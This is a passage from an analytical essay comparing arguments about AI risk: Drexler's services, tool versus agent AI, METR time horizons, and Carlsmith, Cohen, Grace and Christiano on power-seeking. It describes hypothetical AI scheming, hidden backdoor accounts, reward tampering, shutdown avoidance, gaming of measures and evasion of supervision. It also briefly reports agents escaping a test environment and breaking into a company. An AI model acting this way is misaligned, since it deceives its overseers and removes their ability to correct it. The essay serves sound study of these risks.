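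Some writers expect very intelligent systems to cooperate against the people who are trying to check them. Drexler replies that such a conspiracy would be fragile if the systems had different training, information and roles, and if any one critic could expose it. If five critics each have a 60 per cent chance of spotting a false answer, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only about 1 per cent of the time (0.4⁵). But if they all miss the same errors, using five critics is no safer than using one. The safety of this approach therefore depends heavily on how different the services really are.

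### Karnofsky's tools

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in 2012 while assessing Yudkowsky's institute as a possible recipient of donations. His example was Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one, but the user does the driving. A tool may calculate which action would score highest on some measure, just as an agent may, but it then explains the action to a person instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and that people should picture general AI as a tool by default.

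He claimed that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone, because its instructions don't tell it to bring about a result. It might misunderstand a question and answer badly, but it wouldn't scheme to get that answer accepted. A comment in *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* gives an example of how a system that isn't a tool could go wrong. While looking for a cure, it notices that a sufficiently frightening report would lead to the patient's death, which would also end the disease. The commenter expects a tool to avoid this because it works out the answer separately from how to present it.

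The weak point is the person who reads the answer, because a summary can omit the one drawback that matters and people check less as they come to trust the tool. Bostrom also saw a danger in the calculation itself. A tool powerful enough to find plans that no human would think of might also plan its own search, which could start with getting more computing power and removing anyone likely to interrupt it. The tool would have to act while it was still calculating, so Karnofsky's separation would already have failed.

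### Bengio's scientist

Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, set out a more ambitious design with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part generates theories that could account for the data and estimates how probable each one is. Another part answers questions by averaging over the theories:

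P(Y|X, D) = Σ P(T|D) × P(Y|X, T)

Here *X* is the question, *Y* is a possible answer, *D* is the data and *T* is a theory. The designers would train the system to give accurate probabilities, without rewarding it for anything that happened after it answered.

They also want to use it as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AIs. Suppose an AI agent proposes changing a power station's controls. Under a theory with a 90 per cent probability, the chance of serious harm is 0.1 per cent, and under a rival theory with a 10 per cent probability, it is 20 per cent. The weighted average is about 2.1 per cent. If the operators allow no more than 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the change, although a system that relied only on the more probable theory would have allowed it.

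Ordinary language models are also predictors, but they learn to predict what people write, including plans, threats and lies. A model that predicts such text well can also play the part of someone with a goal. Scientist AI is supposed to treat a sentence as showing only that somebody wrote it, and to estimate separately whether it is true. The argument for its safety is that a system trained this way would have no goal of its own and could act only through its answers. The proposal was a research plan, with no full-scale system to test. No computer can average over every possible theory, so a real version would have to approximate, and the guardrail would be least reliable in situations unlike its data.

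### Branwen's argument for agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will abandon tools for agents. His first reason is economic. People want to arrive somewhere without driving, so they would prefer a car that drives itself to a good route on a screen. If human approval takes half the time of each automated trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. Chess players working with a computer could once beat computers playing alone, but from about 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided such games, and their job shrank largely to preparing opening moves.

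Branwen also cites YouTube, whose engineers switched from predicting which video a viewer would watch next to using a system that learned from the later effects of its recommendations. One engineer called this the largest single launch improvement in two years and said that the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". This influence made the system better for YouTube, and it is the kind that a tool's users would want to know about.

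Branwen's other reason is that agents learn better because they choose what to learn from and how to spend their computing time. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a glue fails, to the nearest degree, between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Testing every degree takes about a thousand experiments. If she starts at 500 and uses each result to choose which half to test next, she needs only ten. AI researchers call this active learning. Branwen finds similar gains when a neural network controls which parts of its input it examines, when it stops calculating, or how another network is designed.

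AlphaGo is his best example. It first learned to predict moves in a collection of human games, which brought it to the level of a professional. It then played against itself and became superhuman, partly because it could try positions that no human game had reached, whereas a program that only studies a fixed collection can't fill the gaps in it.

Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent is never less capable than the best tool. An agent can act as a tool by only answering questions, and it can do better when acting helps. The proof holds only if the agent has learned when not to act. It also leaves out the cost of supervision and accidents, which matters to anyone deciding which to buy.

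The economic argument is convincing for jobs where speed matters and mistakes do little harm. Drexler accepts it for what he calls tactical decisions, such as steering a car or intercepting a missile. He doubts it for strategy, where people usually have time to choose. The United States spent decades revising its nuclear strategy, although the strategy allows for a response within minutes. An AI that could make an excellent strategic decision could also offer several excellent options, so a leader has little to gain by letting the AI choose.

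The examples in Branwen's learning argument show that AI gains from making choices, but they give no reason to think it gains from caring about the distant future. The engineer's method works because each test depends on the last, and a bounded service could use the same method and then stop. Choosing which words in a sentence to examine doesn't give a translator any aim in the outside world. AlphaGo did pursue a goal, but only until the end of the game.

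### Putting an agent together from services

Suppose the factory owner gets tired of approving everything and writes a short program. It gets the next step from the planning service, has the other services carry it out, uses the criticism service to check whether profits have risen, and then repeats. The services haven't changed, but the combination now pursues profit in situations that nobody foresaw, so it is goal-directed. Its goal is long-term because the program has no stopping point.

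The services might even recommend being turned into agents. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool looking for the best plan should consider every resource its user has, including itself, and that it may be the most useful one. If a factory owner asks for the cheapest way to run the factory, an honest answer could be to let the AI run it.

Drexler concedes that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services working together might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He expects people to build general agents unless somebody actively prevents it, and he expects good services to make building them easier. He denies only that people would have a compelling practical reason to build them. He says companies can buy almost everything they want as bounded services, and that stable parts are easier to test than one machine that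 keeps changing.

Drexler's own example of a system that maximises money weakens this argument. A person who wants to get rich without supervising anything would see an advantage in an AI with an open-ended instruction to make money, even if the economy as a whole would do better without it. Drexler says such systems present particularly difficult problems but doesn't explain how to stop people from wanting them.

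### What developers built

Drexler published his report shortly before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early general language model. Companies went on to train a few foundation models, which he hadn't expected. These large models learn from a broad range of data, and developers can adapt them to many uses. The same model can now translate a contract, write a program and plan a holiday. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* says his report gave the impression that developers would instead train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy.

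If the designer, the tester and the critic are all copies of one foundation model with different instructions, they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Drexler's argument against conspiracies among AI systems relied on the systems having different training, so a company that uses one model for every role loses much of that protection.

Drexler was right about some other things. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* credits him with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. Companies also improve their models centrally and then release fixed versions, much as he described. Four years after publishing his model, he judged in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* that it fitted reality quite well at an abstract level, even though language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. In *AI Prospects*, he has since suggested that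 being a generalist will become a specialised role. That reconciles the model with generalist AI, but it also makes the model hard to refute, because it now allows for both specialists and generalists.

Branwen's prediction about the market has been more accurate. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Code and Codex, coding agents that read a project's files, change them, run the tests and try again if the tests fail. The user gives an instruction and often doesn't check the work until the agent has finished.

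*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that this was to be expected, since customers want agents and training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that got out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. The incident shows a model finding an unexpected way to finish its task, but doesn't show that the model had a goal that lasted beyond the task.

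Even so, a coding agent is closer to Drexler's services than to Bostrom's superintelligence. It does a job for a client, using a model that doesn't change while it works, and stops when the job is finished. Branwen was right that people would want AI that acts, but so far they have mostly bought it to do individual tasks.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures how long a task they can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve to the results:

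P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. With a horizon of four hours and *β* set to 1, a model would complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
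|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The correction hardly affects the trend, because the time horizon grew about two hundredfold in just under three years. In the January figures, it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

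In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the last row is weak evidence of how far beyond 16 hours the model could go. The hours measure how long the tasks take people, and the AI may finish much sooner. A model still fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, which would be unacceptable for most unchecked work. Software tasks with clear tests are easier to score, and probably easier to train for, than running a factory.

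### Long tasks and long-term goals

An AI with a time horizon of 16 hours can keep working towards one result through many steps and setbacks. This is evidence that it is goal-directed, but not that it has a long-term goal.

Suppose two AI agents each spend 16 hours moving a company's records to a new database. Both plan the steps, recover from errors and finish the job, but the second also leaves itself a hidden account on the company's computers so that it can return later. METR would give both the same score because it measures only whether they completed the task. A longer time horizon would make the second agent more capable of carrying out its plan, but nobody could learn from the score that the plan existed.

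To find a long-term goal, researchers would have to look for other evidence, such as an AI that repeatedly gives up a little success on its present task for a later advantage, or one that keeps pursuing an old aim after its instructions change. People may be too quick to assume that such goals exist. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, traces our intuitions about intelligence to the biological evolution of every intelligence we had known. A person who works hard all day also wants to eat and stay alive, but those wants come from being an animal and aren't necessary for working hard.

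Long tasks make one part of the older argument more relevant. An AI with a two-week task has reason to avoid being switched off during those two weeks, and perhaps to obtain more computing power, even if it is indifferent to what happens afterwards. It has much less reason to take over the world than an AI with a permanent goal, but it could still do serious damage in two weeks. If the owner starts a new task whenever the old one ends, the AI may have reason to avoid shutdown or seek computing power nearly all the time.

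### The concerns that remain if Drexler is right

Drexler's account keeps recursive self-improvement but removes the unified agent and the long-term goal. There is then no agent to carry out the takeover Bostrom describes, unless people build one or the services combine into one. The concern that people will have too little time still applies almost fully. Drexler says that ordinary dangers, such as accidents, crime, military instability and lost jobs, could arrive sooner and be more acute than people expect.

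Services can also cause harm by doing what their clients ask. Someone who wanted to attack a hospital could order the parts of the attack separately, and each service might complete its bounded task as designed. Companies could order advertising and entertainment that people find hard to resist and later regret. A government or company that owned the best services could gain enormous power over everyone else, even if every service worked as intended.

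Drexler responds to the danger of hostile agents by arguing that powerful services will, or readily could, come first. People could then use those services to strengthen computer security, watch for threats and contain any agent that appeared later. This plan is reasonable if the services do come first and defenders prepare in time. But companies were selling agents by 2025, when no one had security services as strong as those he describes. Those agents were far from superintelligent, so the plan could still work, but agents and defences are now developing at the same time.

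## Carlsmith's argument that agents may seek power

Drexler hoped that people would have strong AI services in place before powerful agents appeared. That leaves open how agents could endanger humanity if they came first and no intelligence explosion made them superintelligent. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the most detailed attempt to explain this. Carlsmith, who was then working at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, still assumes that AI systems will plan to achieve objectives. But his argument doesn't depend on a machine that rewrites itself, a single AI that rules the world, or an agent that maximises expected utility.

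### Three properties

The argument is about AI systems with three properties:

| Property | Meaning | Something that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion | A program that only plays Go |
| Agentic planning | It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world | A thermostat |
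| Strategic awareness | Its model is good enough to show what would follow if it gained or kept power over people | A self-driving car |

AlphaGo plans its moves, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. A strategically aware system could work out what would happen if people tried to turn it off, about as well as a person could, and it would use the answer in its plans. A language model that writes a business plan on request is a planner only if it chooses its words because they serve some objective.

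Carlsmith calls a system with all three properties an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware). It doesn't have to be a general AI or a single program. The factory owner's combination of services would qualify if it were capable enough and understood its situation, even though none of the services qualifies on its own.

Like Shah and Branwen, Carlsmith expects people to build such systems mainly because they would be useful. But he warns that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities an AI will need for a given task.

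### Why a planner might seek power

Many AI failures do not involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a fault in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. People could suffer badly, and engineers would then repair the system. If the system instead broke into other computers to calculate better ways of supplying that one town, or stopped the engineers from disconnecting it, it would be seeking power and working against the engineers.

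Carlsmith argues that an APS system with faulty objectives will usually have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. This is instrumental convergence again, and sceptics reply that plenty of intelligent people have no wish to rule anybody. Carlsmith answers that it depends on how much effort power takes to get and how likely the attempt is to succeed. Most people don't try to build a billion-dollar company, because the effort is enormous and would probably fail, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A very capable AI might be able to gain power just as easily.

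Law and conscience also restrain people, so the cheque example shows only that someone who doesn't normally seek power may do so when it is easy. Carlsmith also gives an example from AI, in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. The players learned to seize the blocks and ramps in their world and lock them in place. But nobody had tried to discourage this, and the developers of a powerful AI presumably would.

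Carlsmith accepts that training might produce an AI that never considers plans to gain power. He thinks this would be delicate, because the AI would have to understand how power could help it and consistently ignore that. He considers this step of his argument one of the most likely to be wrong.

### The six premises

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. All of them concern the period up to 2070.

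| | Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways when people use them than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| 4 | Some will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
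| 5 | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 per cent and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises exactly. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He gives only the new total in his note, but raising the probabilities of premises 3 and 5 from 40 to 60 per cent would produce it.

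Premise 3 concerns how hard it is to control what an AI pursues. Developers usually have to reward something that correlates with what they want. In one well-known case, they rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along a boat race course, and it drove in circles hitting the same blocks. Even a perfect test can select an AI with the wrong objective. In a simulation by the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman, creatures could escape predators by hiding in trees. The creatures evolved such a strong attraction to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave.

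But an AI can have such faults without ever encountering the situations that would expose them. Carlsmith thinks it will be very difficult to build an AI that would never seek power in any physically possible situation. He is much less sure that it will be very difficult to build one that doesn't seek power in the situations it actually encounters. Developers could also limit its abilities, watch it closely and give it reasons to cooperate. For these reasons, he gives the premise a probability of only 40 per cent.

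People would use a risky system if it were useful enough. Carlsmith compares such a system to a species of genetically engineered chimpanzees that are more intelligent than we are and will design vaccines in return for food and entertainment. At first, scientists keep the chimps in a laboratory. Then a pandemic starts, or a rival country puts its own chimps to work on military strategy, and it becomes harder to refuse their help. Eventually some of the chimps get an opportunity to take what they want.

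The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gives a 35 per cent chance that this won't happen, partly because smaller accidents should have alerted people by then and companies have good reason to avoid such disasters. In premise 5, he thinks people would be more likely than not to regain control after the damage.

These numbers are guesses, as Carlsmith says. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. He also notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it, which could bias his estimate upwards.

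Others think the method makes Carlsmith's risk estimate too low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that he asks how a catastrophe could come about rather than how to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. If safety also requires several things to go right, multiplying their probabilities would make safety look improbable. A reader commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought it overconfident to be 95 per cent sure that no such disaster would happen.

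The reviewer's concern about framing is reasonable. Carlsmith tried to check whether framing affected his estimate by restating the argument with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. But he chose those numbers to agree with the earlier ones, so the match is weak evidence that framing had no effect. The six premises are more useful for finding where people disagree than for estimating the risk.

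### Slow growth and many agents

Carlsmith distinguishes five scenarios that people often confuse when they talk about an AI "take-off". Capability could grow quickly, or faster than expected from past trends. One group could get far ahead of the rest. AI could speed up AI research until growth became explosive, or a particular AI could repeatedly improve itself, which is the only scenario he calls "recursive self-improvement". He says any of these could make a difference, but he doesn't assume that any of them will happen.

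They matter most for premises 4 and 5, because slower growth gives people more time to learn from failures. Carlsmith gives several reasons why that may not be enough. People can notice a problem without being able to solve it. If they penalise an AI for lying, for instance, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't detect. Accidents may also become rarer only because the systems have learned when they would be caught, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. And some companies or governments may carry on despite the warnings. Climate change, for example, is still getting worse, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about climate change in the 1980s.

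Carlsmith also mentions technologies that people have restrained. Several countries cut back nuclear power after accidents, and people have largely avoided human cloning on ethical grounds. A visible AI disaster with an obvious culprit would probably provoke a faster response than gradual climate change. Slow growth therefore makes his conclusion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Carlsmith's argument does not require one AI to defeat all the others. If many AI systems ran most of the economy and most of them sought power in unintended ways, people could lose control even while the systems competed with each other. Similarly, chimpanzees have no say in what happens to the world, even though no single human rules it. Competition among the systems might also help people, because they could use some systems to contain others.

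In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical debate, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) treat power-seeking and the singularity hypothesis as separate arguments. An intelligence explosion would be one way to get systems capable enough to take power, but they mention two other ways AI could acquire it. Because software is easy to copy, a very large number of moderately capable systems could act together. People might also hand over power voluntarily, as an army does if it lets AI control its drones.

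Both of these explanations need further assumptions. A million copies of an AI are dangerous as a group only if they cooperate, and an army can take back control of its drones unless something prevents it. But neither explanation depends on an intelligence explosion, so refuting the singularity hypothesis would remove only one of the three.

### How far ahead the agent must look

Gaining power takes time, and an agent has reason to spend that time only if it will benefit afterwards. Suppose an agent can earn 1 unit at every step, or spend 10 steps gathering resources and then earn 2 units a step. If *N* steps count towards its goal, it earns *N* units by starting immediately and 2(*N* − 10) by gathering resources first, which is more only if *N* is greater than 20.

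| Steps that count | Works normally | Gathers resources first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 180 |

An agent that looks 15 steps ahead will therefore leave the resources alone, even if it is perfectly rational and has no scruples. But a more capable agent doesn't need to look as far ahead for gathering resources to be worthwhile. If it could gather the same resources in two steps, it would only need to look more than four steps ahead. Carlsmith similarly warns that a time horizon short enough to be safe for one system may not be safe for a stronger one.

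Supervision raises the threshold. Suppose people catch the agent 40 per cent of the time when it gathers resources, and shut it down before it earns anything. Its expected earnings from gathering resources are then 0.6 × 2(*N* − 10), which exceed *N* only if more than 60 steps count. If they catch it half the time or more, gathering resources lowers its expected earnings, however many steps count.

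The steps could take minutes or months, so an agent might have reason to gather some resources during a long task even if it doesn't care what happens afterwards. That reason doesn't necessarily extend to taking over the world and keeping it. Carlsmith's definition of an APS system doesn't require a long-term goal, but he says the most dangerous systems have one, because it gives them more time to use power and a reason to behave well until they get power. An agent with a short-term goal is also more likely to give power up when it has finished. Grace likewise says the claim that a goal gives an AI reason to control everything doesn't apply to agents that care only about the near future.

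Some of Carlsmith's premises therefore require AI to plan further ahead than other premises do. An AI might do a trillion dollars of damage within a single task, but for humanity to lose power permanently, some systems would probably have to aim to keep that power for a long time, or people would have to keep giving new tasks to systems that never fully give up the power they gain. Carlsmith thinks giving AI short-term goals could help with safety, but he doubts that developers will limit AI to such goals, because companies and governments have long-term aims and will want to automate the work of pursuing them.

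### Goals that reach beyond training

In a later report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith examines whether training would produce such a goal. He uses "scheming" to mean that an AI pretends to be aligned during training in order to gain power later. An AI has a reason to do this only if it cares about what happens after the training episode ends.

Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the period over which training actively pushes the model to get good results. This period can be longer than a single interaction. Suppose a company trains a sales assistant on one conversation at a time, but scores it by whether the customer is still buying a month later. The conversation lasts ten minutes, but the incentivized episode lasts a month, so a goal about next week would fall within it.

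Carlsmith describes two ways in which a goal could come to reach further than that:

- The model might acquire the goal by accident. Later it understands that it is in training and that a good score will help it achieve the goal, so it starts to scheme.
- Training might favour the goal because it leads to scheming. A model that wants almost anything in the distant future has reason to score well now, and training reinforces whatever scores well.

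The second explanation is more worrying because it would apply to a huge variety of goals. But a model whose only goal is to do its present task well also has reason to score well, and unlike a schemer, it doesn't first have to work out a plan about the future. The second explanation doesn't show that training is more likely to produce the schemer. To scheme, an AI would also have to know when it is in training, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists as a separate precondition.

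Carlsmith says in his section on episode length that longer episodes and deliberate training for long tasks affect how likely an AI is to develop long-term goals. Developers have moved towards longer tasks since he wrote, which makes his question more pressing.

### Ricón and Cohen start from other premises

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, thought that many people dismissed the danger because the usual stories sounded like science fiction. In *Set Sail For Fail?*, he rules out advanced nanotechnology, superhuman powers of persuasion and recursive self-improvement. The AI he describes can do anything a human mind can do, about a hundred times faster, and it has an excellent memory and plans better. It can deceive people only as well as the best human con artist.

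Ricón then assumes that somebody has given this AI the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable. This separates two questions that Carlsmith has to answer together: whether an AI would turn against people and whether it could beat them. Ricón concludes that the AI could be very dangerous, but stresses that the danger depends on where and when it exists. It could do little in the Amazon jungle or in seventeenth-century London, but today it could rent computers almost anonymously and impersonate people by voice and video.

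Ricón's argument is simpler and narrower because it assumes the AI's goal. He says he isn't trying to show that an AI with an arbitrary goal would be dangerous, or how likely any of this is. His AI is still a single agent with a goal that could take years to achieve, so self-improvement is the only thing he removes from the scenario critics describe. If he is right, the defences people build matter as well as the AI's goals, and he recommends investing in a world that can withstand a hostile AI.

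In their 2022 paper *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne instead try to derive the harmful goal. Imagine that a person judges an AI's work and types a score into a computer, which passes it on as the reward. The AI's experience fits both the theory that it gets rewards for satisfying the person and the theory that it gets them whenever a high number reaches the computer. A capable agent could test this by tampering with the number, and it would find that the second theory predicts its rewards better. It would then have reason to take control of the computer and keep people away from it permanently.

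The paper's six numbered assumptions include rational planning under uncertainty, experiments that lose the agent little, and an ability to beat less capable opponents. They don't include self-improvement or a long planning horizon, but the conclusion depends on a long horizon. If the agent looks only 15 steps ahead, as in the example above, it may lose more than it gains by seizing the computer. Cohen and his colleagues mention short-sighted agents as one possible way to avoid the problem. Their argument also concerns an AI whose goal depends on its reward. A trained AI may instead end up pursuing something that used to go with the reward, as Ackley and Littman's creatures did with trees.

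### Would the goals be so bad?

Besides making the point about pseudo-agents, Grace's 2022 essay questions how far an AI's values would have to differ from ours to cause a disaster. People's values already differ, and most of us don't think it a catastrophe that someone else's will shape the future. An AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse. Grace therefore says someone has to show that an AI's values won't be close enough to ours to avoid disaster, not just that nobody can align an AI perfectly.

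She suspects that it might be. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because a future that left out one component, such as our dislike of boredom, could be worthless. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because they look wrong without a nose. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but an AI trained on photographs rarely leaves it out. If AI can learn our values as well as it has learned faces, the errors could be small.

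The comparison is imperfect because a planner may, in effect, search for plans that exploit its own mistakes, whereas a program that draws faces doesn't search for pictures that do. Suppose an AI has learned to score plans by how much people would like them, but it scores one bad plan in 10,000 far too highly. If it picked plans at random, this error would rarely matter. If it searches a million plans for the highest score, it will find about a hundred of these bad plans and probably choose one. Carlsmith argues more generally that optimising harder for an imperfect measure tends to make it a worse guide to what people wanted. He adds that an AI can understand human values well without pursuing them.

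Grace acknowledges one large exception, which is an AI that only pretends to have learned the intended goal. Its real values could be almost anything. Her argument is therefore weaker against scheming than against accidental errors.

Carlsmith doesn't claim that an AI must share our values exactly. A cleaning robot can be safe without knowing its owner's political views, as long as it doesn't seek power that nobody meant it to have. Grace's objection is a stronger challenge to his sixth premise, that losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who thought there was an even chance that the AI's values would be tolerable might lower the probability of that premise from 95 to 50 per cent, which would roughly halve Carlsmith's original estimate.

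She also observes that much of the argument would apply to corporations, which pursue goals, can do things no individual can, and don't care about everything people care about, yet they haven't taken over the world. Carlsmith replies that corporations consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values partly guide them. Neither would be true of an organisation made up entirely of AI. That answers the comparison, but it also means we can't learn much from the history of corporations about how such an organisation would behave.

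Grace's most general complaint is that markets and training may push AI towards having goals, but nobody has measured how strongly, or how goal-directed an AI must be before it is dangerous. Carlsmith can reply only with his own estimates. Better evidence would have to come from real agents, such as those that broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, in July 2026.

### From useful power to disaster

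Thorstad objects to arguments of this kind for a different reason. He argues that an agent wouldn't necessarily seek power just because power would be useful to it, let alone seek enough to disempower all of humanity. He has also criticised mathematical theorems that some researchers use to support the fear of power-seeking AI.

A small case illustrates the idea behind such theorems. An agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to one outcome, and the second leads to a room from which the agent can reach any of three others. If its favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of the four, there is a 75 per cent chance that it will choose the second door. In this sense, most goals give an agent reason to keep its options open.

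But developers don't pick goals at random. If they train an AI to want the outcome behind the first door, the number of outcomes behind the second is irrelevant. Bales and colleagues make the same criticism of writers on both sides, and say the relevant goals are the ones future systems will actually have. They add that anyone who thinks those goals will be close to arbitrary should explain why more clearly than people have so far.

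Carlsmith partly answers this objection. In addition to the theorems, he gives reasons to expect errors in training, and he puts serious damage and the loss of all human power in separate premises. He also discusses what could stop an AI that had caused serious damage from going on to take all power from humans. Even an AI that outperformed the best individual researcher or general might not outperform a whole country. It might need money, computers, laboratories and human workers, and it would have to hide its actions from people who might have other AI systems helping them.

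Thorstad is right that this is the least supported part of the argument. Carlsmith's 40 per cent for premise 5 rests on little more than his sense that, after a trillion dollars of damage, things would be going very badly. If we lower the premise to 5 per cent and keep the others unchanged, the overall probability falls to about 0.6 per cent. That would still be a serious risk when human control of the future is at stake, but it is far below the near-certain doom that Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

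Removing the planning would change much more. Carlsmith says he would be substantially reassured if AI systems that plan and understand their situation turned out to have no special advantage. Other systems could still do a great deal of harm, but he thinks people could contain that harm more easily because the systems wouldn't try to gain more power or resist attempts to stop them.

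## Loss of control and misuse without a hostile agent

Carlsmith thinks people could contain the harm done by AI systems that don't seek power. Paul Christiano is less confident. In *What failure looks like* (2019), one source of the newer arguments Adamczewski listed, he says that a malicious AI suddenly overpowering humanity is probably not how things will go wrong, and he describes a slower failure in two parts. In the first, people lose control of society because they use AI to get what they can measure, without any AI plotting against them.

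### Getting what we measure

Some goals are much easier to measure than others. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but it can't use trial and error to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly check whether he decided correctly. AI makes it easy to try enormous numbers of strategies, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well we achieve goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure.

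One of his examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Suppose a city asks an AI to find the policy that leads to the fewest reported crimes:

| Policy | Crimes | Share that victims report | Reported crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| More patrols | 9,000 | 50% | 4,500 |
| A report form that takes two hours to fill in | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 |

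The AI recommends the form because the form gets the best score, even though it prevents nothing. The AI can do this without wanting to deceive the city.

People would notice this and choose a better measure, such as a survey of how safe residents feel. That would work until the AI found that residents feel safer when they hear less about police failures. Christiano expects people to keep up for a while by improving their measures and banning particular abuses. But as the systems become more complex, people will need AI to find and repair the faults, and they will have to judge that AI by some measure too. In his scenario, companies eventually make their profits mainly by manipulating customers and regulators, and when investors try to use their wealth for some purpose, their advisers only make them believe they are succeeding.

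People may never all agree that something has gone badly wrong. They would be getting richer for a time, and what was happening would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some could reasonably argue that the AI systems' aims were no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

This half of Christiano's story doesn't require a unified agent, recursive self-improvement or a long-term goal. It does require some goal-directedness, because he describes millions of systems that pursue simple goals and collectively resist reform. But a goal as modest as raising this month's sales would be enough.

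The weak step in Christiano's argument is the claim that people will lose the ability to repair their measures. Officials were manipulating crime figures long before AI, and auditors and journalists have often caught them. Christiano therefore has to show that AI will help the people who exploit a measure more than the people who check it. He argues plausibly that the checkers will also depend on AI that they can judge only by measures, but he has no evidence of how large the effect would be.

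### Influence-seeking systems

The second half of Christiano's story is closer to Carlsmith's account of power-seeking agents. As in Carlsmith's later account of scheming, an AI that wanted influence would have reason to score well in training, and training keeps whatever scores well. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such an AI, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default. He thinks it possible, but less likely, that this would happen nearly every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

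He compares suppressing these systems to an immune system, which works only while it can outthink what it is fighting. If AI outthinks people, people will have to automate the suppression, and the AI that runs it may seek influence too. Meanwhile, the influence-seekers make money for their owners and give sensible advice. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail, and their failures disrupt others. The influence-seekers stop cooperating once they have more to gain from controlling what is left than from keeping their owners happy. People could also lose control quietly, if generals gave an order one day and found that an automated army ignored it.

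Christiano also points out that if people promptly fix every small failure, they may never experience one large enough to persuade them to commit to a thorough solution. The unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 show that some warnings arrive early, but they don't show that people will respond adequately.

The second half of the story requires goal-directed systems whose goals extend far enough ahead to make future influence worth waiting for. It doesn't require a single agent. Christiano says the problem is the same in one computer as in a whole economy of interacting systems. It doesn't require self-improvement either, although he thinks rapid progress would make both halves worse and is frightened even if people have several years. Showing that training rarely produces long-term goals would therefore rebut most of the second half but very little of the first.

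### How a state could stop needing its people

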